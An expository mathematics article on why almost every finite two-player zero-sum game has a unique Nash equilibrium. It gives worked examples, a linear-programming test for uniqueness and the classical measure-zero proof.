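# Generic uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and its limits in games with more players or shared interests

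## What it means for a game to have one equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Almost every such game with finitely many actions has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A property is generic when it holds for almost every member of a class, so this result is called generic uniqueness. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, credit it to a 1950 paper by H. F. Bohnenblust, Samuel Karlin and Lloyd Shapley. Others, including Bailey (2024) in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, cite a book by the economist Eric van Damme.

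Many other games have several equilibria, and then nobody can speak of "the" equilibrium without a further reason for picking one.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of actions, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently. Games with many moves fit the same form if each complete plan for playing them counts as a single action.

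Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting case. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, player 1 wins one unit from player 2; if they differ, player 2 wins one unit from player 1. These are player 1's payoffs:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

A two-player game is zero-sum when the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A single table of player 1's payoffs, a matrix, therefore describes the game completely, because player 2's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

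In matching pennies, a theory of rational play cannot consistently recommend one action to each player. As van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, one player would lose under any such recommendation and would do better to turn the coin over. Players therefore need mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. Its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

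A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Every action in a player's support must then be a best reply to what the others do, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping it. This condition is enough to solve matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 shows heads more than half the time, player 2's only best reply is to show tails every time, and against that player 1 should never show heads. The same contradiction arises if player 1 favours tails, or if player 2 favours either side. Both must therefore play heads and tails with probability one half, and each wins nothing on average.

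John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. In a passage that van Damme quotes, Nash arrived at the concept from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique", but his theorem does not guarantee that a game has only one equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with a coordination game in which two players receive 2 each if both choose their first action, 1 each if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each plays the first action with probability one third and expects only 2/3, and Nash's principle gives no way of choosing among the three.

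Robert Aumann introduced a looser notion, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from the recommendation, given that the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and many games have other correlated equilibria too.

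Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, meaning only one way for a mediator to recommend moves privately so that neither player gains by disobeying. Write HT for the probability that the mediator recommends heads to player 1 and tails to player 2, and define HH, TH and TT similarly. Player 1 wants a match, so he obeys "heads" only if HH ≥ HT and "tails" only if TT ≥ TH. Player 2 wants a mismatch, so she obeys "heads" only if TH ≥ HH and "tails" only if HT ≥ TT. Together these give HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH, so all four probabilities equal one quarter, the same as for two independent fair coin tosses.

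### The value, and why equilibria come singly or in infinite families

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. For every finite two-player zero-sum game there is a number v such that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most v on average whatever player 1 does. The number v is the value of the game, and a strategy that secures it for its player is an optimal strategy. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that these guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy. A player can make the odds of a random choice public but has to hide its outcome.

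Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* describes a card game in which both players can guarantee themselves a better expected result by mixing. Player 1 picks one of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 2 guesses until correct, hearing "high" or "low" after each miss, and pays player 1 one unit per guess, including the correct one. With pure strategies, player 1 can guarantee receiving only 1, and player 2 can guarantee paying at most 2 by guessing card 2 first. In the optimal mixed strategies, player 1 picks cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Player 2 guesses card 2 first with probability 3/5, and uses the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 with probability 1/5 each. Player 1's strategy guarantees an expected payment of at least 9/5, and player 2's guarantees at most 9/5, so the value of the game is 9/5.

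The minimax theorem also implies that the equilibria are exactly the pairs made of one optimal strategy for each player. Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium with payoff c to player 1. Player 2 cannot lower the payoff by changing strategy, so x guarantees player 1 at least c. Player 1 cannot raise it, so y holds player 1 to at most c. The most that player 1 can guarantee is v, and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 is also v, so c = v and both strategies are optimal. Conversely, if x and y are both optimal, x guarantees player 1 at least v and y holds player 1 to at most v, so the payoff is v and neither player can improve on it by changing strategy.

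Three facts follow at once:

- All equilibria have the same payoff, v.
- Equilibria are interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y), because each is again a pair of optimal strategies. This can fail once a third player joins, even if payoffs still add up to zero.
- The set of equilibria is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If x and x′ each earn at least v against everything player 2 might do, then any weighted average of them does too, since expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. The same holds for player 2.

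A zero-sum game therefore has either one equilibrium or a continuum of them. It cannot have exactly three, as the coordination game does.

### Value, interchangeability and uniqueness

People often say loosely that a zero-sum game "has a solution", which can mean that its value is unique, that its optimal strategies are interchangeable, or that it has only one pair of optimal strategies. The first two claims hold for every finite two-player zero-sum game, while the third holds for almost all of them.

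A variant of matching pennies shows that a zero-sum game can have one value but many equilibria. Give player 1 a third action, sitting out, which pays 0 whatever player 2 shows. The value is still 0, and player 2 must still toss a fair coin, since any bias would let player 1 win on average. But player 1 can now sit out with any probability from 0 to 1, as long as they toss a fair coin otherwise. All of these strategies are optimal, and each guarantees player 1 an average payoff of 0. An adviser can therefore recommend any of them to player 1, but an observer can't use the theory to predict whether player 1 will play at all.

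So the value and interchangeability are enough to advise the players. Unlike players of the coordination game, each can pick any optimal strategy without wondering which one the opponent has in mind. If the equilibrium is also unique, an outsider can predict which actions each player will use, and how often, provided both play optimally.

An optimal strategy is safe against any opponent, but it may not be the most profitable one against a careless opponent. Brandl and Brandt trace the debate over why a player should stick to it to at least Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 paper on the "reluctant duelist". The usual answer is that equilibrium play makes sense when the players know each other to be rational and know each other's beliefs, which are strong assumptions. Brandl and Brandt replace them with two weaker conditions on the sets of actions that count as plausible. All of a player's plausible actions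 must be best responses to a single belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible in the game without the implausible actions.

For generic zero-sum games, these two conditions determine the equilibrium supports, both in the game itself and in every smaller game formed by deleting actions. The derivation depends on each of those games having only one equilibrium. In the coordination game, the same conditions allow all three equilibrium supports. Even in the zero-sum case, they don't determine the probabilities within the support, so Brandl and Brandt's result predicts which actions the players will use but not how often.

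### What "almost all" means

A zero-sum game in which player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n is defined by m × n payoffs, so it can be treated as a point in a space with m × n dimensions. Matching pennies is the point (1, −1, −1, 1) in four-dimensional space, and the sit-out variant, with three actions against two, is a point in six-dimensional space. "Almost all games have property P" means that the games without P form a set of measure zero, which is a set that can be covered by boxes whose total volume is as small as we like. For example, a line has measure zero in a plane, and a plane has measure zero in three-dimensional space.

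Four of the six dimensions of the sit-out game can stay put while the other two vary. Let sitting out pay player 1 an amount a when player 2 shows heads and b when player 2 shows tails, and leave the pennies part alone. Each pair (a, b) is a point in a plane, and one can work out exactly which points give more than one equilibrium:

- The line a + b = 0. Against a fair toss, sitting out then pays the same as playing, so player 1 can switch between them. The original game, with a = b = 0, lies here.
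- The half-line on which a and b are equal and positive. Player 1 always sits out, and player 2 can bias the coin a little without giving player 1 a reason to return.
- The two half-lines on which the smaller of a and b is exactly 1 and the other is larger. Player 2 settles on one side of the coin, and against that side two of player 1's actions tie.

At every other point of the plane the equilibrium is unique. The exceptions form a few lines, which have no area. These lines are a closed set, so the games with a unique equilibrium form an open set, meaning that a small enough change to the payoffs of such a game leaves its equilibrium unique. Games with a unique equilibrium are also dense, meaning that some lie as close as one likes to any exceptional game. The same is true for zero-sum games of every size, and the uniqueness theorem explains why.

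Moving off a line makes the equilibrium unique again, but which equilibrium results can depend heavily on the direction of the move. If b falls from 0 to −0.01, player 1 should never sit out. If b rises to 0.01, player 1 should sit out 200 times in 201 and otherwise show heads.

Drawing payoffs at random from a distribution with a density produces an exceptional game with probability zero. But payoffs in real games rarely arise that way. For example, sitting out pays exactly 0 when no money changes hands under the rules, and rules like this often make a game exceptional.

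"Almost all" also depends on the class of games being measured. Zero-sum games have measure zero among games with unrestricted payoffs, as Bailey notes for games with many players, so a statement about almost all games in the larger class need not hold for zero-sum games. Generic uniqueness in zero-sum games also does not carry over to the larger class. The coordination game still has three equilibria after small changes to its payoffs, and Brandl and Brandt observe that such games fill open regions of the space of two-player games.

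In a 1987 survey for the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics, which Bailey quotes, Aumann called two-player zero-sum theory one of the few parts of the social sciences that make "a fairly sharp, unique prediction". The predicted payoff is always unique, but the predicted behaviour is unique only in games with a single optimal pair of strategies. Almost all two-player zero-sum games have a single pair, but to know whether a particular game does, one has to check its payoff matrix.

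## How to test whether a given zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium

The test is to find one equilibrium and then check whether another exists. A computer can do both routinely, because the optimal strategies of a zero-sum game are the solutions of two linear programs. A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### Finding one equilibrium

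Let player 1 choose a row i of the payoff matrix and player 2 a column j, and write a(i, j) for what player 1 then receives. Player 1 wants the probabilities x₁, …, xₘ that guarantee the highest average payoff. The program is to maximise v subject to

a(1, j)·x₁ + … + a(m, j)·xₘ ≥ v for every column j,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. Player 2 wants the probabilities y₁, …, yₙ that concede the least, so the second program is to minimise w subject to

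a(i, 1)·y₁ + … + a(i, n)·yₙ ≤ w for every row i,

again with non-negative probabilities that add up to one. Each program lists only the opponent's pure strategies, because the payoff against a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs against pure ones.

The largest v and the smallest w both equal the value of the game, by the duality theorem of linear programming. Raghavan shows that this theorem and the minimax theorem each imply the other. He also notes that if all payoffs are rational numbers, each player has an optimal strategy whose probabilities are rational numbers. Software can therefore use exact arithmetic, which matters because the test below depends on whether two numbers are exactly equal.

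### Three checks

Suppose the programs return x for player 1 and y for player 2. This pair is an equilibrium. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, proved that it is the only equilibrium if and only if it passes these checks:

- Equal sizes. The two supports contain the same number of actions, k.
- Invertibility. Take the k × k table of payoffs between the used rows and the used columns. Add a column of −1s on the right and a row of 1s below, with a 0 in the corner. This bordered matrix must be invertible. If k = 2 and the table has p, q in its top row and r, s below, the determinant is p − q − r + s, which must not be zero.
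- No ties. Every unused row earns player 1 strictly less than v against y, and every unused column costs player 2 strictly more than v against x.

You can run the checks on any equilibrium the software finds, because if the game has several, each of them fails at least one check.

Wu and colleagues needed an exact condition because they were studying a designer who changes a game's payoffs to steer the players towards chosen strategies, and a second equilibrium would let the players end up elsewhere. They also showed that the only restriction on a unique equilibrium is that the two players' mixed strategies have supports of equal size. For any such pair of strategies, they constructed a generalised rock-paper-scissors game in which that pair is the only equilibrium.

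The card-guessing game from the previous section passes this test. Player 1 uses all three cards and player 2 uses three of the five sensible guessing plans, so the sizes match. The payoff matrix for these cards and plans has rows (1, 2, 2), (3, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1), and its bordered matrix has determinant 5. Against player 1's optimal strategy, player 2 loses an average of 2 units with either unused plan (guessing in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1), compared with 9/5 with the used plans. The optimal strategies given in the previous section are therefore the only ones.

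To see why passing is enough, suppose (x, y) passes and (x′, y′) is another equilibrium. Equilibria are interchangeable, so x′ must earn v against y. Rows in the support of x earn v against y and all other rows earn less, so x′ uses only rows in the support of x. Likewise, y′ uses only columns in the support of y.

Now let x play against y′. No row earns more than v against y′, but x earns v on average, so each of the k rows in its support earns exactly v. This gives k equations, and the probabilities in y′ must also add up to one, so there are k + 1 equations. There are also k + 1 unknowns, the k probabilities and v. The bordered matrix is the matrix of this system, so if it is invertible, the system has only one solution and y′ = y. The same argument shows that x′ = x.

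Conversely, suppose the no-ties check succeeds, but either the bordered matrix is not invertible or player 2 uses more columns than player 1 uses rows. Then player 2 can shift a little probability among the used columns without changing what any used row earns. The unused rows earn strictly less than v, and they still do after a small enough shift, so the shifted strategy is also optimal. If player 1 uses more rows than player 2 uses columns, player 1 can make a similar shift.

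### Why an unused action must not tie

The need for the no-ties check is less obvious than the need for the other two. One could imagine an unused row that earns exactly v against y but that player 2 could exploit whenever player 1 used it. No optimal strategy would then include that row, and the equilibrium could still be unique.

The equalizer theorem rules this out. By this theorem, if a row earns exactly v against every optimal strategy of player 2, then player 1 has an optimal strategy that uses that row. The same holds for columns, which is the version Raghavan proves. Take a game of value 0 and a column against which every optimal strategy of player 1 earns exactly 0. Suppose no optimal strategy of player 2 uses this column. A standard theorem about separating a point from a convex cone then gives non-negative weights on the rows. Rescaled to add up to one, these weights are an optimal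 strategy for player 1 that earns more than 0 against the column, which is a contradiction.

Suppose player 2 has only one optimal strategy, and a row outside player 1's support does as well against it as the rows inside. That row then ties against every optimal strategy of player 2, so the theorem gives player 1 a second optimal strategy that uses it. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, derives from this that every unique equilibrium of a zero-sum game is quasi-strict, meaning that every action outside a player's support does strictly worse than those inside it. John Harsanyi introduced this notion in 1973.

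A quasi-strict equilibrium need not be unique, so the other two checks are still necessary. Norde (1999) proved in *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria* that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, even if the game is not zero-sum. Brandt and Fischer showed in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria* that all quasi-strict equilibria of a given zero-sum game have the same supports. These supports contain every action that any equilibrium uses, and a linear program can find them.

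### A game that changes as one payoff moves

In the following game, player 1 has three rows, player 2 has two columns, and one payoff is a number t that we can vary.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | t |

Player 1 maximises v subject to 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ v and 2x₂ + t·x₃ ≥ v. Player 2 minimises w subject to 3y₁ ≤ w, y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ w and 2y₁ + t·y₂ ≤ w.

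When t = 0.9, the solutions are x = (1/4, 3/4, 0) and y = (1/2, 1/2), with value 3/2. Each player uses two actions, and the bordered matrix has determinant 3 − 0 − 1 + 2 = 4, which is nonzero. Row 3, the unused row, yields (2 + 0.9)/2 = 1.45 against y, which is less than 1.5. The equilibrium is therefore unique. It stays the same for every t below 1, because t affects only row 3, whose payoff against y, (2 + t)/2, remains below 1.5.

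At t = 1, row 3 is the average of rows 1 and 2, so playing it is equivalent to tossing a fair coin between them. Player 1 can therefore take equal amounts of probability from rows 1 and 2 and put the total on row 3. Starting from (1/4, 3/4, 0), this can continue until row 1 has probability 0, at (0, 1/2, 1/2). Every mixture of these two strategies is optimal. If the software returns (1/4, 3/4, 0), row 3 is unused but ties with the rows in use, and the same is true of row 1 if it returns (0, 1/2, 1/2). Any strategy in between uses three rows against two columns and fails the equal-sizes check.

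No two payoffs in the same row or column of the table are equal. In a game with two actions each, that would guarantee a unique equilibrium. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) also shows that a 2 × 2 game has a unique mixed equilibrium whenever it has no pure one. With three rows, neither condition guarantees uniqueness. The game at t = 1 has no pure equilibrium but infinitely many mixed ones.

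For t between 1 and 2, player 1 never plays row 1. Player 1 plays row 2 with probability (2 − t)/(3 − t) and row 3 with probability 1/(3 − t), and the value of the game is (4 − t)/(3 − t).

| t | Player 1's optimal strategy | Player 2's optimal strategy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 1 | any mixture of (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
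| 1.01 | (0, 0.497, 0.503) | (0.497, 0.503) | 1.503 |
| 1.2 | (0, 4/9, 5/9) | (4/9, 5/9) | 14/9 ≈ 1.556 |

The value changes gradually as t passes 1, while player 1's optimal strategy jumps. In any zero-sum game, changing every payoff by at most e changes the payoff each strategy guarantees by at most e. The value therefore also changes by at most e, but there is no such bound on how much the optimal strategies change.

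### Other ways to get the answer

A slower method uses only linear programs. It fixes v at the value of the game, keeps the constraints that make a strategy optimal, and maximises and minimises each probability in turn. The equilibrium is unique if the maximum and minimum agree for every action of both players. In the example at t = 1, row 1 can have any probability from 0 to 1/4, row 2 from 1/2 to 3/4 and row 3 from 0 to 1/2, while player 2's probabilities stay at 1/2. This method takes 2(m + n) extra programs, but it shows how far optimal strategies can differ and avoids deciding whether a nearly singular matrix is invertible. A single extra program is enough for a yes or no answer. *On the uniqueness of solutions to linear programs* (Appa, 2002) constructs one whose optimal value is positive exactly when the original program has another solution, and which also finds such a solution.

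Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley proved a formula in 1950 for the dimension of each player's set of optimal strategies, and Gale and Sherman proved it independently. The formula uses the matrix obtained by subtracting the value of the game from every payoff and keeping only the actions that some optimal strategy uses. The dimension of a player's optimal set is the number of that player's actions in this matrix, minus the matrix's rank, minus one. At t = 1 the matrix has rows (1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so its rank is 1. Player 1's optimal set has dimension 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and is the line segment found above. Player 2's has dimension 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so it is a single point.

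All these methods run in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For two-player games with general payoffs, deciding whether the equilibrium is unique is NP-hard. In practice the programs are small. Wu and colleagues solved a much larger one, with every payoff of a 512 × 512 game as an unknown, in about ten seconds on a laptop.

The test can also be shortened by using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that returns corners of the set of possible solutions. Szilágyi (2006), in *On the Uniqueness of the Optimal Solution in Linear Programming*, proved that a solution is unique exactly when it is a corner and satisfies strict complementarity, the linear-programming counterpart of quasi-strictness. So if the software returns a corner for each player, only the no-ties check is needed, because the other two hold automatically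 if it succeeds.

In 1978 Olvi Mangasarian showed that a solution of a linear program is unique exactly when it remains a solution after any small enough change to the objective. In a game, such a change is like giving player 1 a small bonus for using particular rows. At t = 0.9, a small enough bonus would not change player 1's optimal strategy. At t = 1, any bonus for row 3, however small, makes (0, 1/2, 1/2) the only optimal strategy.

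Hoffman and Millham's 1968 paper *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness of Optimal Strategies* builds on Gale and Sherman's work to give a criterion that can be applied by eye to small games. An action is essential if it appears in some optimal strategy. An optimal strategy is not unique exactly when some mixture of the actions it uses gives the same payoff as a mixture of other actions against every essential action of the opponent. At t = 1, an even mixture of rows 1 and 2 gives the same payoff as row 3, so it is easy to see that the optimal strategy is not unique. Larger games have too many mixtures to check by hand, and the linear programs are more practical.

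### The margin, and payoffs measured with error

The no-ties check gives only a yes or no, but the margin of an equilibrium is also informative. The margin is the amount by which the payoff of the best unused action falls short of the payoff of the used ones. In the example with t below 1, the margin is (1 − t)/2, which is 0.05 at t = 0.9 and 0.005 at t = 0.99. In the card game it is 1/5 of a unit.

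The margin matters when the payoffs are estimates. Suppose we measure t as 0.99, with a possible error of 0.02 either way. The measured game has a unique equilibrium, and the true game almost certainly does too, since t = 1 is the only exception in that range. But we cannot tell which equilibrium the true game has. If the true t is 0.98, player 1 should play row 1 a quarter of the time and never row 3. If it is 1.01, player 1 should play row 3 about half the time and never row 1.

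Player 1 loses little by choosing the wrong strategy. If the true t is 1.01, the strategy (1/4, 3/4, 0) still guarantees 1.5, while the value of the game is about 1.503. In general, if every measured payoff is within e of the truth, a strategy that is optimal for the measured game guarantees a payoff within 2e of the true value. A tiny margin is therefore a serious problem when predicting what the players will do, but only a minor one when advising them. It also makes the equilibrium slower to learn from noisy payoffs.

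The prediction can fail even when the margin is large. At t = 1.99, the unused row 1 earns about 0.03 against a value of 1.99, a margin of 1.96. The warning sign is that player 2 uses column 1 with probability only 0.01, and player 1 uses row 2 just as rarely. At t = 2.01, player 1 has stopped using row 2 and started using row 1, and player 2's probability on column 1 has jumped to 0.67. At t = 2, the exceptional game in between, player 2 has a range of optimal strategies.

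Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) show in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that every game with a unique equilibrium has a positive error tolerance ρ. If every payoff that involves at least one used action changes by at most ρ, the new game also has a unique equilibrium, with the same supports. Payoffs between two unused actions can change by any amount. The ρ they construct is at most half the margin, and small enough to keep the used probabilities positive and the bordered matrix invertible. Someone working with estimated payoffs should therefore check the smallest positive probability as well as the margin, and can rerun the test on matrices drawn from the range of error to see whether the supports change.

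## Why almost every finite zero-sum game has one equilibrium

The three checks settle one game at a time, but an older theorem explains why almost every game passes them. In *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) proved that the m × n payoff matrices with a unique pair of optimal strategies form an open and dense set. Most people cite the 1950 version, by Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley.

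### Why both players use equally many actions

The proof starts from the dimension formula in the previous section. As before, we subtract the value from every payoff and delete the actions that no optimal strategy uses. This leaves a matrix with m′ rows, n′ columns and rank r, where the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows or, equivalently, columns.

An average of optimal strategies is also optimal, so player 1 has an optimal strategy x that uses all m′ rows. By the equalizer theorem, we can choose x so that it yields strictly more than 0 against every deleted column. A strategy close to x that uses only these m′ rows is then optimal exactly when it yields 0 against each of the n′ remaining columns. The solutions of those n′ equations form a linear space of dimension m′ − r. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one lowers the dimension by one, and requiring them to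 be non-negative doesn't lower it further, because they are all positive at x.

Player 1's set of optimal strategies therefore has dimension m′ − r − 1, and by the same reasoning player 2's has dimension n′ − r − 1. If the equilibrium is unique, both dimensions are 0, so m′ = n′ = r + 1 and the two supports have the same size.

The equalizer theorem is the first theorem of the memorandum, and its proof there is more geometrical than the one by separation. Suppose every row of a game earns exactly the value against every optimal strategy of player 2. The proof replaces each row by a weighted average of itself and the mean of all m rows, with a small weight α on the mean. This moves the rows, seen as points in space, slightly towards their centre. Shapley and colleagues show that the value stays the same for some positive α. Any optimal strategy of the new game then corresponds to a strategy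 of the original game that guarantees the value and gives every row probability at least α/m. So every row that always earns exactly the value has positive probability in some optimal strategy.

They also proved a converse. Any two convex polyhedra of mixed strategies, one for each player, are exactly the sets of optimal strategies of some game if their dimensions fit the formula and the players have enough spare actions to cut out the polyhedra's faces. When each polyhedron is a single point, this is the fact about unique equilibria that Wu and colleagues needed for their game designer in 2023.

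### Why a small change leaves the equilibrium unique

If a game has a unique equilibrium (x, y) and its payoffs change slightly, the optimal strategies of the new game must be close to x and y. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of games approaching the original whose optimal strategies stayed away from x or y. A limit of those strategies would be another optimal strategy in the original game, contradicting uniqueness.

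Actions with positive probability in x or y therefore keep positive probability after the change. If the change is small enough, the unused actions still do strictly worse than the used ones, so the players still leave them out. Each player has the same k essential actions as before.

It remains to rule out a whole segment of optimal strategies on those k actions. In the original game, the payoff matrix on those actions had rank k − 1 after subtracting the value, so some (k − 1) × (k − 1) block had a nonzero determinant. A small enough change to the payoffs keeps that determinant nonzero, so the rank r cannot fall below k − 1. The dimension k − r − 1 therefore cannot rise above 0, and the new game has one equilibrium.

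Uniqueness also survives small payoff changes that break the zero-sum property. Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, credits M. J. M. Jansen with proving in 1981 that the two-player games with a unique Nash equilibrium form an open set among all two-player games. For example, suppose two firms compete for a fixed market and each also pays a cost for some of its actions. If the zero-sum game without those costs has a unique equilibrium, the game with them does too, provided the costs are small enough.

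### Why exceptional games have measure zero

Shapley and colleagues call a matrix "general" if every determinant in a certain finite list is nonzero. Each determinant is of a square matrix formed by choosing r rows and r + 1 columns of the payoff matrix and adding a row of 1s, or by choosing r + 1 rows and r columns and adding a column of 1s. The list covers every r and every such choice of rows and columns. For r = 1, the determinants are differences between two payoffs in the same row or column.

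A general matrix has a unique equilibrium. To see why, suppose that player 2 has two optimal strategies, y and y′. Take the table of payoffs between essential actions and add a row of 1s at the bottom. Two facts hold about this enlarged table:

- Its columns are linearly dependent. Against y and y′ every essential row earns exactly v, and the probabilities in each add up to one, so the weights y − y′ combine the columns to zero.
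- Its rows are linearly dependent. If x is any optimal strategy of player 1, weighting the payoff rows by x gives v in every column, and subtracting v times the row of 1s gives zero.

The rank of the table is therefore smaller than both its number of rows and its number of columns, so every square block of the largest possible size has determinant zero. At least one of these blocks contains the row of 1s, and its determinant is on the list, so the matrix is not general. If player 1 has two optimal strategies instead, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged.

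The previous section's game, with rows (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, t), has ten determinants on its list. Nine are differences between payoffs, and the tenth, which involves all three rows, is 2 − 2t. At least one of the ten is zero exactly when t is 0, 1 or 2. At t = 1 and t = 2 the game has infinitely many equilibria. At t = 0 it has only one, even though rows 1 and 3 then pay the same against column 2, because player 1 never plays row 3 in equilibrium. So a second equilibrium requires a zero on the list, but a zero does not guarantee a second equilibrium. The list is also too long to serve as a test, since a 10 × 10 game has 335,900 determinants.

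To prove density, we can perturb any exceptional matrix A to A + εB, where B is a general matrix. Each determinant on the list is then a polynomial in ε whose leading coefficient is the corresponding determinant of B, which is not zero. These polynomials have finitely many roots in total, so for every sufficiently small positive ε none of them is zero and A + εB has a unique equilibrium.

However, an open and dense set need not contain almost every point. For example, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an open interval of length 0.05, the second with one of length 0.025, and so on, halving the length each time. The intervals form an open and dense set, but their total length is at most 0.1, so they miss at least 90% of the points between 0 and 1.

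Each determinant vanishes only on a set of payoffs of measure zero, by induction on r. When r = 1, the determinant is a difference between two payoffs and vanishes only if they are equal. For larger r, if all the payoffs in a determinant but one are held fixed, the determinant is linear in the remaining payoff, and its slope is, up to sign, a smaller determinant of the same kind. By the induction hypothesis, the slope vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Where the slope is not zero, exactly one value of the remaining payoff makes the determinant vanish, and a single value has length zero. There are finitely many determinants, so the set where at least one of them vanishes also has measure zero.

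### Why the theorem for all games is not enough

A shorter proof seems possible. Robert Wilson showed in 1971, and Harsanyi in 1973, that almost every finite game, with any number of players, has a finite and odd number of equilibria. A zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, so almost every zero-sum game should have one.

The Wilson–Harsanyi theorem holds for almost every game, but this does not imply that it holds for almost every zero-sum game. Two-player games of size m × n form a space with 2mn dimensions, since each outcome has two independent payoffs, while the zero-sum games form a subspace with only mn dimensions. The theorem would therefore still be true if every zero-sum game were an exception. Brandl makes this point about zero-sum games and about smaller classes of zero-sum games.

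Games with more than one equilibrium are common in some restricted classes of zero-sum games. One such class contains the games in which player 1 has the same action listed twice, such as matching pennies with two identical rows for heads. Player 1 can split the probability of heads between the two rows in any way, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. The same is true of every nearby game that keeps the two rows identical. Games with multiple equilibria therefore fill an open region of this class, although they have measure zero among all zero-sum games.

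Potential games, in which one function describes every player's incentive to change action, posed the same problem. The simplest are games in which all players receive identical payoffs. Harsanyi constructed a smooth map into the space of games and showed that every badly behaved game is a critical value of it, meaning the image of a point where the map's derivative is singular. By Sard's theorem, the critical values have measure zero. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *Regular Potential Games*, found that this map gives no useful information when restricted to games with identical payoffs. They instead applied Sard's theorem to other maps, each valid in only part of the space, with the parts together covering all of it. They concluded that almost all potential games have a finite, odd number of equilibria. This is weaker than uniqueness. In a zero-sum game, the set of equilibria is convex,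 so if it is finite it contains only one equilibrium, but this argument does not extend to potential games.

Determinants can be used to prove that almost every finite zero-sum game has one equilibrium, an argument missing from the general theorem. A second proof uses monotone maps and extends to games with many players in pairwise contests.

### Regular equilibria and van Damme's book

Van Damme's book, the other usual citation for generic uniqueness, centres on regular equilibria, a concept Harsanyi introduced. In equilibrium, every action played with positive probability earns the player's average payoff, so each action's probability times its advantage over that average is zero. This gives one equation per action. Because each player's probabilities add up to one, one equation and one unknown per player are redundant. An equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives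 of the remaining equations, is invertible there.

In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. The two equations are

2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) = 0 and −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1) = 0.

At p = q = 1/2, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and determinant 1, so the equilibrium is regular. Suppose player 1 can also sit out for a payoff of 0. Van Damme notes that the difference between an unused action's payoff and the equilibrium payoff is always an eigenvalue of the Jacobian. Sitting out earns as much as playing, so one eigenvalue is 0, the Jacobian is singular, and the equilibrium in which player 1 never sits out is no longer regular. The same reasoning shows that every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict.

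A regular equilibrium persists when payoffs change slightly. An equilibrium is essential if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium close to it. It is strongly stable if every such game has exactly one equilibrium close to it, which moves continuously with the payoffs. By the implicit function theorem, a regular equilibrium has both properties. Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, proved that a regular equilibrium is also perfect and proper, two conditions that require an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the players. Swenson and colleagues quote van Damme's judgement that regular equilibria have "all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect".

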